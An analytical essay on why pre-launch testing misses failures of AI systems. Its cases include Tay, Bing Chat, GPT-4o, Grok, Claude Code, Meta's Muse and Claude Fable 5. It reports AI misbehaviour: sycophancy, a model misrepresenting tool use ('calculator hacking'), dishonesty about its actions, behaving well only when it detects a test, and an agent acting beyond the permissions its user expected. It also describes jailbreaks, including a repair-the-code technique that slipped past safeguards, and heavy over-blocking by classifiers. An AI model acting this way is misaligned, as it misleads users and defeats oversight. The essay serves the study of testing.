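Ordinary use also differs from testing in more mundane ways. A tester often asks one question, grades the answer and starts again, while a user may keep a conversation going for two hours or return to it the next day. Some assistants carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next, so the same question may get a different answer after months of use. People also connect agents to their own mix of email, calendars and shops. Developers don't test every combination, since ten optional tools already allow 1,024.

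### Tay and Bing Chat

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot. Within 24 hours, a group of people had coordinated an attack that made Tay post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

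Microsoft tested its next famous chatbot, Bing Chat, much more thoroughly. Bing Chat was part of the company's search engine and used OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that red teaming of GPT-4 began in late summer 2022 and that a team of experts then red-teamed the chatbot itself over many rounds. Other testers looked for faults without attacking it. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview to people on a waiting list.

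Microsoft's new AI chatbot was soon hostile to Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter. It complained about news coverage of its mistakes, insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

After the first week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could make the bot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It also learned that people were chatting for entertainment, a use it "didn't fully envision", and that some sessions lasted two hours.

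That week, 71 per cent of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs-up. This is weak evidence about long chats, because only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft gave the 1 per cent figure in a later post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, which announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. The limit was a quick remedy, but it didn't change the model, and it also cut off long chats that were going well.

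### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updated the personality of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. An update released in late April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI also found that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two reports on the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and more embarrassing.

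To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seems to have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

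Before launch, OpenAI ran its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, programming and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of ordinary users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

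None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

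The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it looked at users' thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. To reduce the flattery, staff changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

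OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected people to find it subtle, but they noticed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a more worrying case in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied them.

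OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the launch was staff's impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. It also said it would announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

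There is some evidence that OpenAI kept the most important of these promises. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used tests for deception to track progress, not to stop a launch. Outsiders can't tell how often it has launched a model despite similar doubts, but here internal testing found a behavioural problem and the company acted on it.

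### Grok's old instructions

Developers also change the software and instructions around a model, which sometimes has worse results than releasing a new model would. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind these replies and accidentally restored a set of old instructions.

The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human, and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. When a thread contained hateful posts, Grok added its own. It posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it sometimes did so unprompted.

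xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the bot after the change had been live for 16 hours. Staff experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new system prompt.

Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which Musk, who runs xAI, gave a different explanation. He said that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. Both explanations may be true. The old instructions could have brought out a tendency the model already had, in which case removing them made the tendency less visible but didn't fix it.

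Microsoft had warned in 2023 that Bing Chat could go wrong by copying a user's tone. In its old instructions, xAI asked Grok to do almost exactly that. One company's public failure doesn't protect another company's users unless someone writes a test based on it.

### Two agents in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks that it had become worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them.

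Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline users reported to three separate changes, which the company had fixed or reversed by 20 April. The model had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different users at different times, so people described different symptoms. This made the problem harder to diagnose. The public noticed the decline, but only Anthropic could examine the software and find the causes.

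Anthropic had made one of the changes on 26 March to save time when people returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use of the product by Anthropic's own staff. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) gives three reasons why staff did not reproduce it: it appeared only in old sessions, another change hid it in most command-line sessions, and an experiment running only inside the company confused the results. Staff were therefore testing a slightly different product from the one customers had.

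Within days of its launch in September 2026, Meta's personal agent Muse arranged a pickup that the seller didn't know about. Matt Robb had let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and set a time to collect the keyboard. Robb was not at home, and the buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

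Robb had given Muse standing permission to answer messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Meta was still investigating when *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) described the case, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A test that checked only whether Muse could agree a sale would have counted this as a success.

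Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported in November that Meta employees were worried about other things Muse had done without being asked. They feared it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These concerns are unconfirmed, and an explanation from Meta would be more useful than either story.

### Why testing missed these failures

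A failure can get past testing because nobody tested for it, because people tested under the wrong conditions, or because somebody noticed it and the developer launched anyway. Muse is hard to classify without knowing how Meta tested it. The other cases are easier to classify, though the classifications of Bing Chat and Grok are partly guesses.

| Launch | Why testing missed the failure | Would more testers have helped? |
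|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft had not tested for this kind of attack | Yes, if some were hostile and could work together |
| Bing Chat | Testers probably had too few long, aimless chats | Yes, if they chatted for as long as real users did |
| GPT-4o | No test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI discounted its experts' doubts | Not if OpenAI had only collected more ratings |
| Grok | xAI probably did not try the changed code on enough real threads | Perhaps, but a sample of recent threads might have been enough |
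| Claude Code | Staff did not reproduce the conditions that triggered the bug | Yes, if they used the customers' version and returned to old sessions |

A larger crowd is most useful for finding behaviours that nobody thought to test for, because someone may trigger them by accident. When the test conditions are wrong, adding people helps only if they also use the product differently. For example, a thousand paid testers who each ask Bing five questions would miss any failure that appears only at the fifteenth.

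Testing with more people won't correct a developer's bad decision about evidence it already has. Suppose 55 per cent of users prefer a flattering version of ChatGPT. An A/B test with 1,000 users would make OpenAI fairly confident that most people prefer it, and a test with a million would make it almost certain, but neither would measure whether the flattery is good for them.

Yet the public's reaction got OpenAI to withdraw the update. In the A/B test, people could give their opinions mainly by pressing a button or choosing between answers. After the launch, they could explain what bothered them, post examples and see that others had noticed the same thing. A few hundred volunteers who can write to the developer might therefore be more useful than a million ratings, if someone who can stop the launch reads what they write.

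Microsoft may also have noticed and discounted some of Bing Chat's failures before launch. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* says the company launched it despite knowing about its odd behaviour. If so, Microsoft mostly learned from the preview how much the problem mattered.

### Predicting failures from real conversations

Developers can try to simulate ordinary use before launch. For Bing Chat, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might become harmful. An AI system then simulated the user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations. This method produces many conversations with little human work, but the templates cover only harms that the experts thought of.

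*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations before launch. OpenAI takes a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. AI systems search these replies for new kinds of bad behaviour and count the known kinds. After the launch, OpenAI counts the known kinds again in real use and compares the two rates.

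In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use.

For a predicted rate p and an observed rate r, the error is the larger of p/r and r/p. If something happens in 10 of every 100,000 replies, predictions of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. The median error across the launches studied was 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions.

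The method's value also depends on the alternatives available to a developer. OpenAI normally uses difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Assuming that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one takes even less work.

| Compared with | What they compared | Result for replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | Whether a rate would rise or fall, where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 |
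| Difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's rates of forbidden content | Closer in 6 of 9 categories |
| The last model's rates | All of GPT-5.4's rates | Closer in 11 of 20 categories |
| The last model's rates | GPT-5.4's rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Closer in 8 of 11 categories |

Replaying conversations was clearly better than difficult prompts for predicting whether a problem would grow. But it was not more accurate overall than assuming no change, because GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories. Replaying did better than that assumption where rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but nobody knows before the launch which rates those will be.

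The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic's staff had a similar problem when they used a different version of Claude Code from the one their customers used.

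Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but they ran the search afterwards, and calculator hacking is a single example and a fairly common behaviour.

GPT-5.2 also rarely recognized replayed conversations as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and about 99 per cent or more of ordinary tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would therefore be much more likely to reveal its bad behaviour in replayed conversations than in ordinary tests.

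Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased agent could do real damage if OpenAI let it send emails or edit files during the test. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. It tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by its own employees. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the imitation is realistic, but not that its predictions come true after a launch.

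Outside researchers can use a rougher version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

Replay would probably have caught Grok's failure, since xAI could have run the changed code on the previous day's threads. It might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but only if someone had set the grading system to check for it or the search for new behaviour had found it. Replay could not have shown how a person's messages change after days of flattery, because it keeps the earlier conversation fixed and generates only one new reply. To catch the Claude Code failure, the replay would have had to include the idle hour. Tay, Bing Chat and Muse were new products, so their developers had no earlier conversations to replay.

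Testing before launch can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. But if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week in April 2025 had just one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week.

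## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was opened to everyone?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It believed that without safeguards the same model could help criminals break into computer systems and help expert teams develop biological weapons. The launch was a bigger risk than those of Bing Chat and GPT-4o, whose failures were rudeness and flattery and whose developers thought them fairly harmless. It is probably the closest case so far to public testing of a model that its developer considers dangerous.

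### One model under two names

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to some security teams and companies that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said then that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

In June, Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with cybersecurity safeguards, and to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, without them. Much depended on the safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions shows. In a test that used known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88 per cent of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had offered the public until then, did so in 9 per cent.

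Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A detector reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests are answered by Opus 4.8, which is much worse at hacking, and the user sees a notice. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and work on developing frontier AI.

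Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocks a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only material in this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted more false positives so that it could launch sooner.

### What testing had found before the launch

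In its launch post, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, most of the attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
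| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about hacking within hours; later, several steps of some attacks, but not complete long attacks reliably |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on another method | A working attack on Firefox and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
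| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5 per cent of short tasks completed, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic estimated the bounty's 1,000 hours from the number of attempts, which works out to about 36 seconds per attempt. UK AISI and Trajectory Labs got further by spending days developing one approach. Bounty participants could not fully automate their attacks. They also could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which Anthropic acknowledges real attackers could do. The private bounty was also short, and only people who passed Anthropic's checks could enter.

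These results are good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier models, but not that its safeguards were impossible to get past. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### Less than four days in public

Soon after the launch, a well-known hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. The hacker posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It added that talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the classifiers, which are separate systems, according to SecurityWeek's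 *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Nobody seems to have checked either account independently. The screenshots are weak evidence because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an alarming answer in a Fable conversation may come from the older model. Anthropic can check its records, but it has an interest in denying that someone broke its product at launch.

The documented finding came from researchers at Amazon, who gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find a program's weaknesses.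 In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon is not a typical member of the public. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and was a Glasswing partner. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. But the technique needed no special access, and any customer could have found it by chance.

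Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a direct call from Jassy to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the finding and told the White House that people could remove Fable 5's guardrails. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and the next morning.

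On Friday afternoon the government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use them, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Eastern time, less than four days after its launch. The Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, which many of them were using to repair software.

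On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's concern followed from Anthropic's repeated descriptions of models of this class as too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be considered serious (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

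Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tried the report's examples on them. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

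Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need a model to do, which is to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

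*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that many other models could review code similarly, and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued these models than of what Amazon had found.

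Anthropic's comparison is persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence of what else the technique could find, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted. If an attacker asked Fable 5 to repair a complicated program with no known flaws, and it revealed one that no other public model could find, the government's concern would be justified. Anthropic lists finding such flaws among the things it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block. Neither side appears to have published a test of this. The NSA may have had further evidence, but it has not explained its judgement in public.

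Testers had already reported worse failures before the launch. UK AISI had got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of some attacks, and Trajectory Labs had attacked Firefox using a model with very similar safeguards. Anthropic published both results on launch day. Axios quoted a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. The Miami Herald quoted another source close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

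Amazon's report therefore added little to what was already known about the safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much failure is acceptable. Anthropic thought narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and aimed to make broad ones slow and expensive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry could hardly release anything. This argument is strong if the jailbreak gives attackers no more than weaker models do, but even a narrow jailbreak could do a lot of harm if the model is much better at the task.

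The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. Sacks said that the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who said the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Another Anthropic source said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Most of these claims come from unnamed people on one side or the other. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the controls.

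Semafor's report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos is even harder to judge. It relied on an unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the answer is too vague to help an attacker. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

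The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Variations of it might still work, just as variations of a known attack worked against KataGo. Fable 5 may have done better than KataGo, because a classifier could learn to recognize the task however it is worded, but showing this would require new attacks by people who knew about the change.

The repair also supports part of Moussouris's argument. She had said that nobody could fix this behaviour without harming defenders. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique, but the company acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that attackers could use other models, while most defenders would never qualify for Mythos.

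### Too many harmless requests blocked

False positives had annoyed users since launch day. One security researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" set off the guardrails, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Another thought strict limits were sensible at first and that Anthropic could relax them later. False positives were worse in biology. Moussouris mentioned that a question about whether bees pass gas had set off the biological weapons filter. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

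Anthropic's tests before the launch did little to predict how users would experience this. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.01 per cent for Fable 5 without a system prompt and 0.49 per cent in its chat app. But the switch to Opus 4.8 was active during these tests, so if Fable 5 passed a harmless question to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 answered it, the test would probably have counted this as a success, even though a user would have seen a notice and an answer from a weaker model.

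At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this was not a false positive rate, because it included requests that the classifiers were right to block. Still, most flagged users were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker and the system flagged one in 20, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would come from people who were not attackers. The rate also varies widely between users, so a biology student might see the notice every day while a novelist never does.

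Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions and said at launch that this would frustrate people, so the public did not discover that the safeguards were too broad. But users showed which questions were blocked in practice and how absurd some of the blocks were.

They also got one rule changed within two days. At first, Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, it made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding the limits had also made it harder for Anthropic to learn of its mistakes, because users can't report a false positive if they don't know that a safeguard has changed their answer.

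Anthropic took about two months to revise its biology classifier. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained it. The new version, released on 7 August, cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. People could now get help with understanding symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to the weaker model, so it remained of little use to professional biologists.

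The 85 per cent figure covers all biology-related switches, so it is not the share of false positives that Anthropic removed. The company says the classifier still generally blocks dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how well the narrower version resists jailbreaks. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic only made the classifier more accurate or also gave up some protection.

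### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and let everyone use it to look for flaws in source code. Less than three months earlier, the government had shut down Fable 5 because of a way to get it to do this. Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking. Anthropic had evidently come to think that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk, much as Moussouris had argued, but the release does not show that the government agreed.

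Anthropic widened the safety margin for other hacking requests because the model was more capable. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's classifiers still intervened more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. The biology safeguards stayed the same.

Anthropic also changed how it described its test results. For Fable 5, it had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level on a scale it had proposed after the shutdown. That could be true even if there were jailbreaks at the second-highest level, so readers can't tell from the two statements whether the safeguards had improved.

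When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers could report possible hacking jailbreaks. This was closer to public testing of the real product than the earlier public bounty, which had used Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again with a less restricted Mythos version for approved organisations. The company does not appear to have published the HackerOne programme's results, so outsiders don't know how many jailbreaks people have reported since July or how serious they were.

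## How much does it prove when the public finds few failures?

Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's private bounty received 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. If the submissions were independent of each other, like rolls of a die, a developer can use simple statistics to work out how much they prove. They prove much less if most were a few people's variations on the same ideas.

### A clean run of independent trials

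Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

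p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

If OpenAI Five had won all 7,257 of its games at Arena, the upper bound on its loss rate would have been 3/7,257, or about 0.04 per cent. To show that an agent fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million uses with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

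Language models in use process billions of queries a day, so even a failure rate of one in a million would mean thousands of failures daily (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

The formula should count only uses in which somebody would have noticed a failure. If a developer's monitoring catches one failure in ten, three million apparently clean uses support a bound of only one in 100,000. This problem is serious for prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still give its user a normal-looking answer. The uses must also involve the same product. A clean record for Claude Code from before Anthropic's changes of spring 2026 would have been poor evidence about the product after them.

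### Attackers can keep trying

For the 2,000 submissions to Anthropic's private bounty, the bound is 0.15 per cent per submission. An attacker with that chance of success on each attempt would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

In Gray Swan's contest with 13 models, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would find nothing with probability 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, and might call the model secure. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

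Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be too pessimistic. The 0.5 per cent is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty, and contestants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose attempts succeed 1 per cent of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task has only about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A person who has already failed 100 times may also be stuck on an idea that doesn't work.

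The calculation can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from the model's replies, look for easier tasks and reuse whatever works. When the contest's organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has one of these attacks therefore succeeds about half the time, rather than once in 200 attempts.

OpenAI Five won 459 games at Arena before its first loss, which puts an upper bound of 0.65 per cent on its loss rate. The bound held, as it lost 0.6 per cent of its games over the whole event. But one team beat it ten times in a row, which a bound on its loss rate against the average opponent could not predict.

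A clean test is also weaker evidence when the attempts are similar. If the 2,000 submissions to Anthropic's bounty were 50 ideas with 40 small variations each, they would be closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound would be about 6 per cent.

### A few people make most of the attempts

In the contest with 13 models, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This shows only that each model remained about as easy or hard to exploit throughout the contest. It doesn't show whether a model had many weaknesses or few, because the organisers counted a reworded attack as a new success, and a contestant with one good trick could keep the total rising. So even if contestants were using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes would not necessarily become rarer, unlike discoveries in the software bug bounties.

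Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's SecAlign and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL began to succeed more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. They think contestants may have discovered effective strategies and then reused them. Successes against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped around the time contestants discovered attacks that worked on many models. If the contest had ended after 3,000 attempts per model, several of these models would have looked safer than they were.

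The 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88 per cent of the attempts, or about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The 50 participants with the most successes also accounted for about 88 per cent of the successes. If these were the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others and had more successes mostly because they tried more. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the concentration to a small number of skilled participants, which may still be true if those people chose harder targets.

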